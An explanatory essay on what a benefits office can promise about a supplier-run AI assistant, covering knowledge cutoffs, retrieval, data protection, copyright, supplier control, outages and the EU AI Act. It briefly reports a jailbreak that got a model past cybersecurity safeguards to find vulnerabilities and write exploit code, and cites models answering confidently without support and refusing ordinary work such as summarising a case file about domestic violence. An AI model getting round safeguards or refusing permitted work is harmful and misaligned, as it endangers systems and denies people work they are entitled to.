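The loss is the quantity that training reduces, summed over the description. If a 100-byte description has a total loss of 69.3, the surprise is 69.3 ÷ (0.693 × 100), or 1 bit per byte. For the historical models, surprise was higher for events after their cutoffs than for earlier ones, while for Llama 3.1, a modern model, it changed little with the date of the event. This is good evidence that the cutoffs have an effect, but it can't show that no later information leaked into the training data. The vocabulary in a description of a television broadcast would be enough to produce high surprise in a model with a 1913 cutoff, even if a few later facts had leaked in.

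Individual questions are better at finding leaks. Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters and a cutoff at the end of 1930, correctly named the person who was American president in 1936. Its developers' announcement, *Introducing talkie*, also reports a test of the model's surprise at nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*. The Decoder reports that facts about Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations got past a classifier meant to stop them. Later text can enter the training data through a 1960 preface to a 1925 book, or through a wrong date in a library catalogue. Another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes writes "Digitized by Google", a phrase added when books were scanned.

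Date limits also make a model less capable. On a set of easy school science questions, TypewriterLM got 43 percent right, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model little more than half its size, got 77 percent. Some of that gap comes from having far less training text, and some from the state of science in 1913. More recent cutoffs are also possible. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists a family of models made for financial forecasting, with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024.

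Benefit rates change every year, so the benefits office would like to know which year's rates its assistant learned. The supplier's stated cutoff won't settle this. Luo and colleagues cite research showing that a model's actual cutoff often differs from the one its developer reports. If these researchers couldn't keep knowledge of 1936 out of a model they had built to exclude it, the office shouldn't expect an ordinary supplier to know exactly where its model's knowledge stops.

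### Answering only from approved documents

Most institutions don't train models, so they try to control what the model reads when it answers. Retrieval, which the office can set up itself, works as follows. Software splits the office's approved guidance into short passages and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a claimant asks a question, the software makes a vector for the question too and compares it with the stored ones, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

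similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the vector for the question and d is the vector for a passage. If a passage is on the same subject as the question, the two vectors tend to point in similar directions and the passage scores close to 1. The software adds the few highest-scoring passages to the question, with an instruction to the model to answer only from them.

This has advantages over relying on training. When the rates change, the office replaces a document and the next answer can use the new figure. The office can also log the passages it gives the model, so it at least knows exactly what it supplied.

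But "only" is an instruction, and the model can't obey it by setting aside its training, which it needs to understand the passages and write the reply. If the search finds the page saying that a claimant can appeal but misses the page with the deadline, the model may fill the gap from its training. Its training data probably included many appeal deadlines, some from other countries and some out of date. A deadline taken from there will look just as official as the rest of the answer.

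The search makes this more likely because it measures whether a passage is about the same subject, not whether it contains the answer. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), Joren and colleagues, mostly at Google, counted retrieved text as sufficient only if it held enough information for a definite answer. Large models such as Gemini, GPT and Claude did well with sufficient text, but with insufficient text they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The smaller Gemma was wrong on about 10 percent of questions with no documents and 66 percent with insufficient ones. Without documents it usually declined to answer, and a page on the right subject seems to have made it overconfident.

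One remedy is to check whether the passages are sufficient before letting the model answer. Joren and colleagues combined this check with the model's own confidence. Among the questions the model chose to answer, the combination raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10 percentage points, which is useful but well short of a guarantee. Training models to reason better may not solve the problem either. *AbstentionBench* (2025), from researchers at Meta, tested 20 models on questions they should have declined and found that training for reasoning made them worse at declining, by 24 percent on average.

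If the office's search finds a sufficient passage for 90 percent of questions and the assistant declines half of the rest, the assistant will still answer 50 out of 1,000 questions without support from the approved documents. The office can lower that number by improving the search or by making the assistant more cautious, but a more cautious assistant will also decline some questions that the documents answer.

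Commercial products have the same problem. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve documents from the companies' own databases. The tools gave false or unsupported answers between 17 and 33 percent of the time. The tested versions are now old, but the companies had excellent documents and a strong incentive to get the answers right.

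GOV.UK Chat is a close real counterpart to the benefits office's assistant. The Government Digital Service, which runs the British government's website, built it to answer questions from the site's published pages. In a first pilot, which the service reported on in January 2024, nearly 70 percent of users found the answers useful and just under 65 percent were satisfied. The answers were less accurate than the service thought a government site needed, and a few contained made-up information.

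The pilot also showed why user ratings are a poor measure of accuracy. Some users underestimated the risk of mistakes because they trusted GOV.UK. Someone who gets a confident wrong answer about a tax deadline may well rate it as useful because she won't discover the mistake until later. The government kept testing, and in November 2024 it announced a trial with up to 15,000 business users. It set a good example by publishing the disappointing part of the first result, since many other institutions announce a chatbot without ever reporting how often it is wrong.

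The office can honestly promise that it gives the assistant only approved documents and checks whether the answers match them, but it can't promise that the assistant has no other information.

### Data protection and a model trained on almost everything

Two GDPR principles seem suited to limiting what a model knows. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified, explicit purposes and not use it later in ways that conflict with them. Data minimisation requires the data to be relevant and limited to what is necessary for those purposes.

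The old tool fitted both principles fairly well, because the office used past claims to sort new ones and could explain why it needed each field. A general-purpose model fits them badly because it has no single purpose. If a developer describes its purpose as "building a model that can help with almost anything", then almost any text is relevant, and a rule limiting data to what is necessary excludes very little.

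The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed some of this in Opinion 28/2024 (December 2024). It rejected the argument that a trained model is always anonymous because it contains only numbers. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data about people in the training set out of it is insignificant, whether through deliberate extraction or ordinary questions. The Board accepted that a developer may be able to rely on its "legitimate interests" instead of consent, but the developer must show that it needs the data, that less data wouldn't be enough, and that people's rights don't outweigh its interests. The Board did not address when training is compatible with the purpose for which the data was originally collected, which is the hardest part of purpose limitation.

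In their filtering experiments, O'Brien and colleagues removed a twelfth of their documents with little effect on general ability, so a developer will find it hard to argue that it needed every home address and medical anecdote on the web. Some developers already remove such material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that removed or redacted personal data that training didn't need, along with sensitive identifying details. It doesn't report how much got through, but other filters in this field suggest that some did.

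Courts and lawmakers have since tended to favour developers. In May 2025, a higher regional court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training its models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to specify that developers may rely on legitimate interests to build and run AI, subject to safeguards.

According to the Board, an institution that deploys somebody else's model should itself make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it lawfully. The summary of training content that EU law requires providers to publish helps only a little, because it describes broad categories of sources.

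The office has much more control over the facts it supplies itself. It can give the assistant only the pages of a case file needed to answer a question, and exclude other claimants' records from the search. If an erasure request succeeds, the office can delete the document from the store so that the assistant can't retrieve it again. For conversations and retrieved documents, then, both principles still work much as they did with the old tool.

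### Do a model's parameters contain copies?

Copyright law raises a similar question about what is inside a model. In November 2025, courts in England and Germany gave different answers within a week of each other.

The English case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI. Getty Images, a picture agency, dropped its claim about the training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. It still argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. The High Court rejected this argument on 4 November. It accepted that something intangible, such as a model's parameters, can be an infringing copy in principle, but found that Stable Diffusion's parameters did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. The model was therefore not a copy of them, even though it had been trained on copies.

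A week later, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. ChatGPT had produced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in reply to simple requests. The court held that the model must contain the lyrics, and that storing them as probabilities spread over many parameters still counts as making a copy. It also held that the copyright exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for analysis, did not cover this. It found OpenAI responsible for the output too, because the users had asked only simple questions.

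The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court considered lyrics that the model had reproduced, while the English court considered whether a model is a copy merely because it was trained on protected pictures. Models memorise some of their training data and generalise from the rest, so a model can contain one song almost word for word and nothing recognisable of another. Still, the judges reasoned differently about what a copy is. Under the Munich approach, a model that can produce the lyrics contains a copy of them, even if nobody can identify which parameters hold them.

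Neither ruling was final when issued. In December 2025, the English judge allowed Getty to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy, and OpenAI said that it disagreed with the Munich decision and was considering its next steps. If a supplier assures the benefits office that its model "contains no copyrighted text", one successful request for a song lyric could disprove that claim.

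## What can an institution promise about a model another company runs?

The benefits office's third promise was "we answer for how it runs". The old tool stayed the same until the office changed it, but the new assistant depends on a model that runs on the supplier's computers. If the assistant gives a claimant a wrong deadline, the office will probably have to answer for the mistake, as Air Canada did for its chatbot. But the office doesn't decide when the model changes, and it can't keep the model running if the supplier or a government switches it off.

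### Who controls each part

More than two organisations may be involved. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a customer-service chatbot for which one organisation supplies the model, a second hosts it, and a third adds filters and documents. Each usually sees and controls only its own part.

This makes mistakes hard to trace. In another of their examples, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot that she is feeling overwhelmed. Her employer's database supplies her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside company's classifier judges that she is in crisis, and an open-weight model writes a response to the crisis. Her passing stress leads to a formal report. Each part may have worked as its maker intended, so nobody can explain the result without records from all of them.

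The benefits office has a simpler arrangement, with one supplier that both develops and hosts the model. Control is typically divided like this:

| Part | Who decides | What the office can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Supplier | Which of the available models to use |
| Training data | Supplier | Which documents to add through retrieval |
| Updates | Supplier | When to move to a new version, while the old one remains available |
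| Permitted uses | Supplier, through its terms and its training | Stricter rules for its own staff |
| Logs | Supplier, for events inside its service | What to record of its own requests and the replies |
| Price | Supplier, within the contract | How much to use |
| Continued access | Supplier and the governments that regulate it | Whether to keep a tested replacement |

According to *A Framework for Institutional AI Resilience*, an essay by an independent researcher on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI's standard contract lets it update its services without the customer's consent. Under the terms the essay describes, if an update materially reduces what the service can do, the customer's only remedy is to end the contract on thirty days' notice. The terms also limit OpenAI's liability to the fees paid in the previous twelve months. An office that had paid £60,000 in that time could recover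 no more than that, even if the assistant's mistakes had cost it £500,000.

The essay grades an institution's control by its weakest part, so an office that owns its data and software but rents its model gets the lowest grade. This is too strict, because an office whose own payments system blocks unauthorised changes can keep a promise about payments no matter who runs the model.

### What a contract leaves open

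The office could try to regain control by negotiating a better contract. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), by the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, explains the limits of this approach. No contract covers every situation, because the parties can't foresee them all and some terms would cost too much to write or enforce. Grossman and Hart called the right to decide what happens in the remaining situations residual control, and argued that it belongs to whoever owns the asset.

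Suppose the office's contract covers sorting claims, summarising files and drafting letters. Six months later, a new version of the model can also estimate from a claimant's letters whether she is likely to appeal. The contract doesn't mention this ability, so the supplier decides whether to offer it, disable it or charge extra for it. The office can forbid its staff to use the ability but can't remove it from the model.

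Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this branch of economics to AI. They compared the objective a designer gives an AI system to an incomplete contract, because a designer, like two companies writing a contract, can't list everything that matters. The comparison also helps with suppliers and customers. Their contract can't include a specific clause about an ability nobody has foreseen, so such an ability falls under residual control unless a general clause covers new abilities, and even that clause only helps once somebody has noticed the ability.

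Residual control also affects who gains when the parties bargain later. Suppose the office spends £300,000 adapting its work to the assistant. The assistant then saves it £500,000 with this supplier's model, but would save only £100,000 with a rival's, because the office would have to redo its instructions and tests. The contract leaves the renewal price open. If the two sides split the gain from staying together equally, and the supplier's running costs are negligible, the office keeps:

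£100,000 + ½ × (£500,000 − £100,000) = £300,000

That only repays what it spent, so an office that expects this may not invest at all. If it had built the assistant so that a rival's model would save £300,000, it would keep £400,000, which is £100,000 more than it spent. The option to switch to a rival is therefore worth money to the office even if it never switches.

### Changes in behaviour

A supplier can exercise its residual control just by updating the model. Researchers call the resulting change in a service's behaviour over time "drift". In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same tasks. Accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent, while the cheaper GPT-3.5 improved. The June version of GPT-4 also tended to add formatting marks around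 computer code, which a person would hardly have noticed but which stopped the code from running if a customer's software used the reply directly.

Those models are long out of date, but customers still face the same choice. They can ask for a model by its general name and get whatever version the supplier currently provides, or ask for a dated version that stays fixed. The dated version is safer, but it only postpones the change because suppliers eventually retire old versions.

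Services that offer a model under the same name may run different versions of it. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin sent the same prompts many times to 31 commercial services that claimed to run Meta's Llama models, and compared the replies with those generated from Meta's published parameters. For 11 of the 31, the two sets of replies differed by more than chance would explain. This doesn't prove dishonesty, because a host may compress a model to save money or use different settings. But a customer of one of those 11 services who relied on somebody else's tests of Llama would have been relying on tests of a slightly different model.

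They could run this check because anyone can download Llama, but a customer of a closed model has no reference copy. One alternative is to compare text alone, but *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that this often misses subtle substitutions, such as a compressed version of the same model or a different model used for only some requests.

The office can at least watch for the errors it cares about. Suppose it checks 500 new letters each month, and the assistant normally makes a serious mistake in 2 percent of them. If an update doubles the rate to 4 percent, the office should expect about 20 mistakes instead of 10. The difference between two such months has a standard deviation of about 5, so a gap of 10 could still be due to chance. With 2,000 letters a month, the expected numbers are 40 and 80 and the standard deviation is about 11, so the office would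 almost certainly notice. But by then, claimants will have received a month of letters from the new version. The office can avoid this by testing a dated version before switching to it, which is the best reason to insist on dated versions.

### Loss of access

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the company received a US government export directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

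The cause was a report from researchers at Amazon, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). They had found a jailbreak, or a way around some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use one. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government's letter contained no details that would help outsiders judge it.

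Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after about 18 days. Anthropic had not changed the model itself but had added a classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of test cases. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. So customers who had tested Fable 5 in its first three days got back a slightly different system under the same name. MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Available Again After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* (2026) reports that subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and would then have to use credits.

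If the benefits office had promised claimants that its assistant would be available 99.9 percent of the time, that would have allowed less than nine hours of interruption a year. An 18-day interruption reduces the year's availability to about 95 percent. The office would have broken its promise without doing anything wrong, and no contract could have prevented this, because Anthropic could not lawfully have kept serving the customers the directive covered.

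The damage was limited because Anthropic's other models kept working. An office could have switched to one of them the same evening if it had already tested its assistant on that model. Otherwise, it would have had to choose between an untested model and no assistant.

A supplier can also end access for commercial reasons. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop providing its models to Cursor, which makes software for programmers. SpaceX also owns the Grok models, which compete with OpenAI's. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the cut-off date, giving Cursor about eleven weeks to prepare.

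Many benefits offices will get their assistant from a small software firm that builds on a frontier model, and someone may well buy that firm. The office could then lose the model because of a deal between two companies it has no contract with.

### Disagreement over permitted use

The longest and most public dispute of this kind is between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarizes the background given in Anthropic's court petition. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025 it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

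Neither side gave way on those two uses. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* describes the department's general position that no private vendor should dictate how it may lawfully use a technology it has acquired. In contract theory terms, the department wanted control over every lawful use, while Anthropic wanted to keep control over two. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and required military contractors to cut commercial ties with it.

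The department relied on two statutes, and courts have reached different results under them. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation under the first statute was "illegal and baseless" and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also found Anthropic had no backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems. But she accepted that the department could choose a different vendor.

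On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. This statute defines supply-chain risk more broadly, and the majority held that it depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought this statute also required malicious intent. The evidence included one case in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and another in which Anthropic objected that a possible operation would break its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes both cases.

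The most useful part of the ruling for other institutions is about training. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority concluded that Claude's training could constrain the department even if Anthropic could never access the model after deployment. This is correct about how models work, whether or not the designation was justified. A supplier can't update or shut off a customer's sealed copy, but the copy keeps all the refusals the supplier trained into it.

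The benefits office could face a milder version of this problem. Suppose the supplier's terms allow the office to summarise case files with the assistant, but the assistant declines to summarise one because it describes violence at home. The office can read the terms before signing, but it can find the trained refusals only by testing, and it may not think to test that kind of file.

The litigation isn't over. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree. The prediction rests on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed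 rulings that had favoured the executive.

The dispute also showed how hard it can be to leave a supplier. In March, Judge Lin remarked that if the Pentagon had real security concerns it "could just stop using Claude". But The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported at the time that Claude was deeply embedded in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using it in its bombing campaign in Iran. The department's deadline for ending all work involving Anthropic was 30 September, seven months after the original order, even though few institutions have more money or technical staff for such a move.

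Meanwhile, on 27 October, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, agreed a 40 percent discount on Claude with no minimum spend. The discount extends to state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that about 500 American government organisations use Claude. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* notes that the agreement does not overturn the Pentagon's designation. A software firm that sells to both a state benefits agency and the military may now need separate versions of its product with and without Claude.

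The agreement is also an example of a supplier changing its prices. Federal agencies had been paying $1 per user. That offer had already been extended once and was about to end, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Agencies now pay for what they use, at a 40% discount. Suppose an agency has 1,000 users and each uses $20 worth of the service a month at full price. The agency paid $1,000 under the old offer and will pay $144,000 a year under the new one. It may still be getting good value, but MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount* reports that the GSA gave no end date for the new terms, so the agency can't be sure what the service will cost in two years.

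### A checklist for suppliers

In February 2026, Kostakis Bouzoukas, who works in technology and was writing in a personal capacity, published a one-page checklist on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. He addressed it to company boards whose products depend on an outside model. It asks for four kinds of control:

- **Updates:** the supplier gives notice of changes, somebody signs off the test results before customers are affected, and the company can pause a change or go back to the old version.
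- **Data boundary:** the company knows what data leaves its systems, where it goes, what the supplier keeps and for how long.
- **Evidence:** the company has access to logs and can reproduce a failure without relying only on the supplier's explanation.
- **Incidents:** both companies use the same severity levels and response times, and each names the people to contact.

The checklist also includes a plan for leaving the supplier and a simple fallback for when the model is unavailable. Bouzoukas adds that the product isn't ready to launch unless managers can show, within one business day of a significant change or incident, what changed, who was affected, and which controls worked or failed.

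This is a good test, and the office could pass most of it without the supplier's help. Suppose caseworkers discover on a Monday that the assistant has been giving wrong appeal deadlines. If the office keeps its own copies of every letter, it can search them to find the affected claimants. It can also tell from its own filter logs whether the check on deadlines failed. It needs the supplier only to find out what changed. The supplier can confirm that it released a new version on Friday, but it may not know why that version gets more deadlines wrong.

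The Fable 5 suspension shows a gap in the test. A customer could have answered all three questions on the evening of 12 June: the government had ordered a shutdown, every user was affected, and no control could have stopped it. That customer would have passed the test and still had no Fable 5 for 18 days. The fallback plan therefore matters at least as much as the test, and the office should practise using it, because caseworkers who haven't written a letter themselves for two years can't be relied on to take over.

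The checklist also works only if the supplier agrees to it. A large bank may get its own contract terms from a frontier developer, but a local benefits office will probably get the standard ones. Buying as a group would help. The GSA has used its size to get lower prices, and a group of public bodies could likewise use its size to ask for notice of updates and longer support for old versions.

### Rules for banks and insurers

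Financial supervisors have made many of these terms compulsory. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to most financial firms since January 2025, covers outside technology services, defined broadly enough to include a hosted AI model. Firms must keep a register of their technology contracts. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm and its supervisors the right to inspect and audit the supplier. It must also provide for a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the firm moves elsewhere. Firms must notify their supervisor of a major incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, which is close to the one-business-day test.

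American banking agencies took a less detailed approach in their joint guidance of June 2023. Its central principle is that a bank remains responsible for any activity it hires another company to carry out. American banks must therefore answer for how another company's model runs, whether or not they promise to.

Legal rules mean that a small bank doesn't have to persuade a much larger supplier to accept the required terms, because both know that the bank can't lawfully sign without them. A benefits office outside finance has no such help, although EU law requires model providers to give some information to those who build on their models.

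But these rules were designed for services such as data storage and payment processing. An auditor can visit a data centre and check whether backups exist, but can't read a model's parameters and determine how it will answer a question next month. A transition period also wouldn't have helped against an export directive. EU supervisors also watch some suppliers directly, and in November 2025 they named 19 of them, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The list didn't include OpenAI or Anthropic, even though banks can reach both companies' models through those clouds.

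### The gateway at Fontys

*Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (Huijts and Suilen, 2025) describes a technical remedy that Fontys ICT, part of a Dutch university of applied sciences, piloted for six months with 300 users. Huijts and Suilen built the system themselves, and no independent party has evaluated it.

Staff and students used a chat page that looked much like ChatGPT. Their requests went first to a gateway, which is software that applied the university's rules. It checked whether the user was allowed to use the chosen model and whether there was money left in the budget, then sent the request to one of several suppliers, using computers in the EU by default. To use a model that ran only in the United States, such as Claude, the user needed approval and had to tick a separate box for each main risk. Some sensitive work went to models on the university's own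 computers.

The main advantage was that the university could change suppliers without changing what users saw. Fontys added Claude Sonnet 4.5 one day after its release. When a DeepSeek model ran too slowly with one host, the team moved it to another. An institution with a gateway like this could have replaced Fable 5 within hours if it had already tested a substitute.

A second supplier can greatly reduce interruptions. If each of two suppliers is unavailable for 5 percent of the year and their failures are independent, both are unavailable at once for 0.25 percent of the year, or about 22 hours. But the failures may not be independent, because two models can run on the same company's cloud and one government order can cover both.

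Huijts and Suilen report no privacy incidents, but a pilot with 300 users is weak evidence about a whole university. By the rule of three, as many as 1 user in 100 could have an incident every six months and the pilot would still have had a 5 percent chance of recording none. At that rate, 10,000 users would have 100 incidents every six months.

Huijts and Suilen describe two problems that the gateway didn't solve. Nobody was responsible for monitoring changes in the suppliers' terms, and the team checked them only when somebody raised a concern. They write that this "sufficed only because nothing changed". The team also had no written criteria for adding or removing models. Huijts and Suilen recommend that a university appoint an AI officer with the authority to make these decisions. This seems sensible, although a small office may have to give the role to someone who already has another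 job.

Their documents for users, based on the model cards that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, show how easily errors get into records that no one is responsible for. The sample card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives its release date as 29 September 2024, but the identifier on the same card ends in 20250929.

The Fontys gateway logged who used which model and how much it cost, but not what they wrote, which protects students' privacy. A benefits office with the same settings would have to keep its letters and chats somewhere else, or it couldn't find out which claimants had been given a wrong deadline. It would also have to explain in its privacy notice why it keeps them. The gateway also adds another supplier, because Fontys used a commercial product, Portkey, which could fail or change its terms.

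### Running an open-weight model

The office could avoid most of these problems by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers. Nobody could update the model without the office's consent, and the office could keep using it even if a supplier ended its service. The office's record of clean tests would also remain good evidence as long as the model, its instructions and its tools stayed the same.

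Using an open-weight model means giving up some capability. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best models overall. At AISI's February 2026 rate, the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so they could complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as they could four months earlier (2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8). That difference matters a lot for investigating software vulnerabilities, but probably little for sorting benefit claims. The gap also grows if the office keeps its fixed version, because a model four months behind at the start will be sixteen months behind a year later.

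The best open-weight models also need expensive hardware, so an office may have to run a weaker one. Fontys rejected self-hosting as its main approach because the equipment and staff would have taken resources away from teaching and research.

Some licences also leave control with the developer. According to *A Framework for Institutional AI Resilience*, Meta can end the licence for Llama 3.3 if a user breaches it, and the user must then delete the model. Other open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, have the much more permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A model that doesn't change can still have abilities that nobody planned, and the office may discover them when it adds a new tool. The office then has to deal with them alone, since no supplier will send an unrequested fix. Neumann and Singh add that open parameters don't make the rest of a system visible. If the office rents its search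 software or filters, it can't see inside them.

The essay on resilience recommends using local models for an institution's most important decisions and outside models for conveniences. It accepts that local models will often be worse, and calls the difference a "capability tax". In a benefits office, much of the harm from using a worse model would fall on claimants. Suppose the office sends 100,000 letters a year, and 1 percent contain serious mistakes if it uses a frontier model and 2 percent if it uses a local one. Using the local model would then mean 1,000 more letters with serious mistakes every year. An 18-day suspension of the frontier model would delay about 4,900 letters, and caseworkers could write the most urgent ones by hand. A wrong deadline can cost someone months of benefits, so the frontier model with a well-practised fallback looks better for letters. If the two models sort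 claims equally well, the local one is better for sorting. The office has to measure both models before it can decide.

### Is this just ordinary supplier management?

Institutions have rented software for decades, and every rented service can change, become more expensive or disappear. A sceptical manager could therefore object that none of this is new. Bouzoukas calls this objection "true, but incomplete". He answers that ordinary supplier reviews assume the buyer controls when changes go live and can reproduce failures in its own environment, and that these assumptions may not hold for a hosted model.

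That answer is not quite enough, because buyers of other online software often lack both kinds of control too. The manager is largely right about prices, data storage and continued access, and the office can use the same exit plans and contract terms that it uses for its payroll service. Someone in the purchasing department probably knows more about those plans and terms than the people who chose the assistant.

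The difference lies in what the office can check after a change. When the payroll service updates its software, the office can run last month's salaries through the new version and compare the figures. If any don't match, either the rules have changed or the software is wrong. The benefits office can't check letters this way, because a new version of the assistant will word nearly all of them differently, and someone has to read them to find the few differences that matter. Improving the payroll service's tax calculation also won't make it start guessing which employees are ill, but a new version of the assistant might well start guessing which claimants are, and the supplier may not know about it when it sends out the update notice.

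## What does the law require of general-purpose models?

A benefits office that signs a frontier developer's standard contract gets only the rights the developer included, unless a law adds others. The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law on general-purpose models, so suppose the office is in Ireland and has to follow the Act.

The first draft of the EU's AI Act barely covered general-purpose models. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published the draft in April 2021 and sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. The draft banned a few purposes, such as social scoring by governments, and classed others as high-risk, including screening job applicants and deciding who gets public benefits. Suppliers of high-risk systems would have to manage the risks, document the systems and make human oversight possible. This approach suited narrow systems, because a regulator could read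 a system's instructions and see what it was for.

A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so under the draft a developer could have sold one for general use and left the high-risk duties to customers who had never seen the training data. Lawmakers changed their minds several times. In November 2021, the Council, which represents national governments, circulated a text that left general-purpose systems alone unless somebody gave them a regulated purpose. In December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, the Council agreed to extend some high-risk duties to them. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for separate duties on foundation models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected and proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The final deal, reached in December 2023, gave general-purpose models their own chapter with two levels of duty.

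### Should the law regulate the model or its use?

In 2022, Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, wrote about the Council's plan to cover open-source models and argued for regulating how models are used. Someone who releases a model for free can't know what others will do with it, and Engler feared that legal duties would drive such people away and leave the field to a few large companies. He thought the organisation that puts a model to a risky use should carry the duties, since it knows the most about that use.

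More than fifty experts and organisations disagreed in an April 2023 brief coordinated by the AI Now Institute, an American research group. They argued that developers make choices about data and design that customers can't see or undo, and that a developer shouldn't be able to escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer.

Each side is right about different failures. If the assistant gives a claimant the wrong appeal deadline, the office can do far more than the supplier to prevent the mistake, because the supplier never sees the letter. But if a model can break into computer networks, a rule about use will mostly bind people who never intended to attack anyone, and only the developer can test for that ability before release. Putting some duties on the developer would also avoid repeated work. If 200 offices each spend 300 hours testing the same model for the same flaw, they spend 60,000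 hours on a test the developer could have run once.

The final Act kept the list of high-risk uses and added duties for models. These two sets of rules apply from different dates, which matters a good deal to the benefits office.

### Duties for every general-purpose model

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission concedes in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that it can't list the abilities a model must have to qualify, so it uses the amount of training computation and the kind of output instead. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations, such as single multiplications, and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

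This is only a starting point. A speech transcription model trained with ten times that much computation is outside the definition if it can do nothing else well.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out four main duties, which have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

- **Technical documentation.** The provider records how it designed, trained and tested the model, and gives the record to the Commission's AI Office on request.
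- **Information for downstream builders.** Organisations that build systems on the model get a separate document. It covers the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, its inputs and outputs, what they need to integrate it, and the type and source of the training data.
- **A copyright policy.** The provider has to identify and respect notices in which rights holders refuse to let their work be used for text and data mining.
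- **A public summary of the training content.** The Commission's template asks large providers for the main kinds of data and the top tenth of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by how much they took from each.

The second duty helps the benefits office most. Under the Act, this document must give the office a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and the provider must keep it up to date. But the required contents start from the tasks the provider intended. A provider that built its model to summarise and draft has no obvious reason to mention that it can also guess from a letter that the writer is ill. If the provider knew about that ability and left it out, the office could argue that the document fell short, but the provider could not have documented an ability that nobody had noticed.

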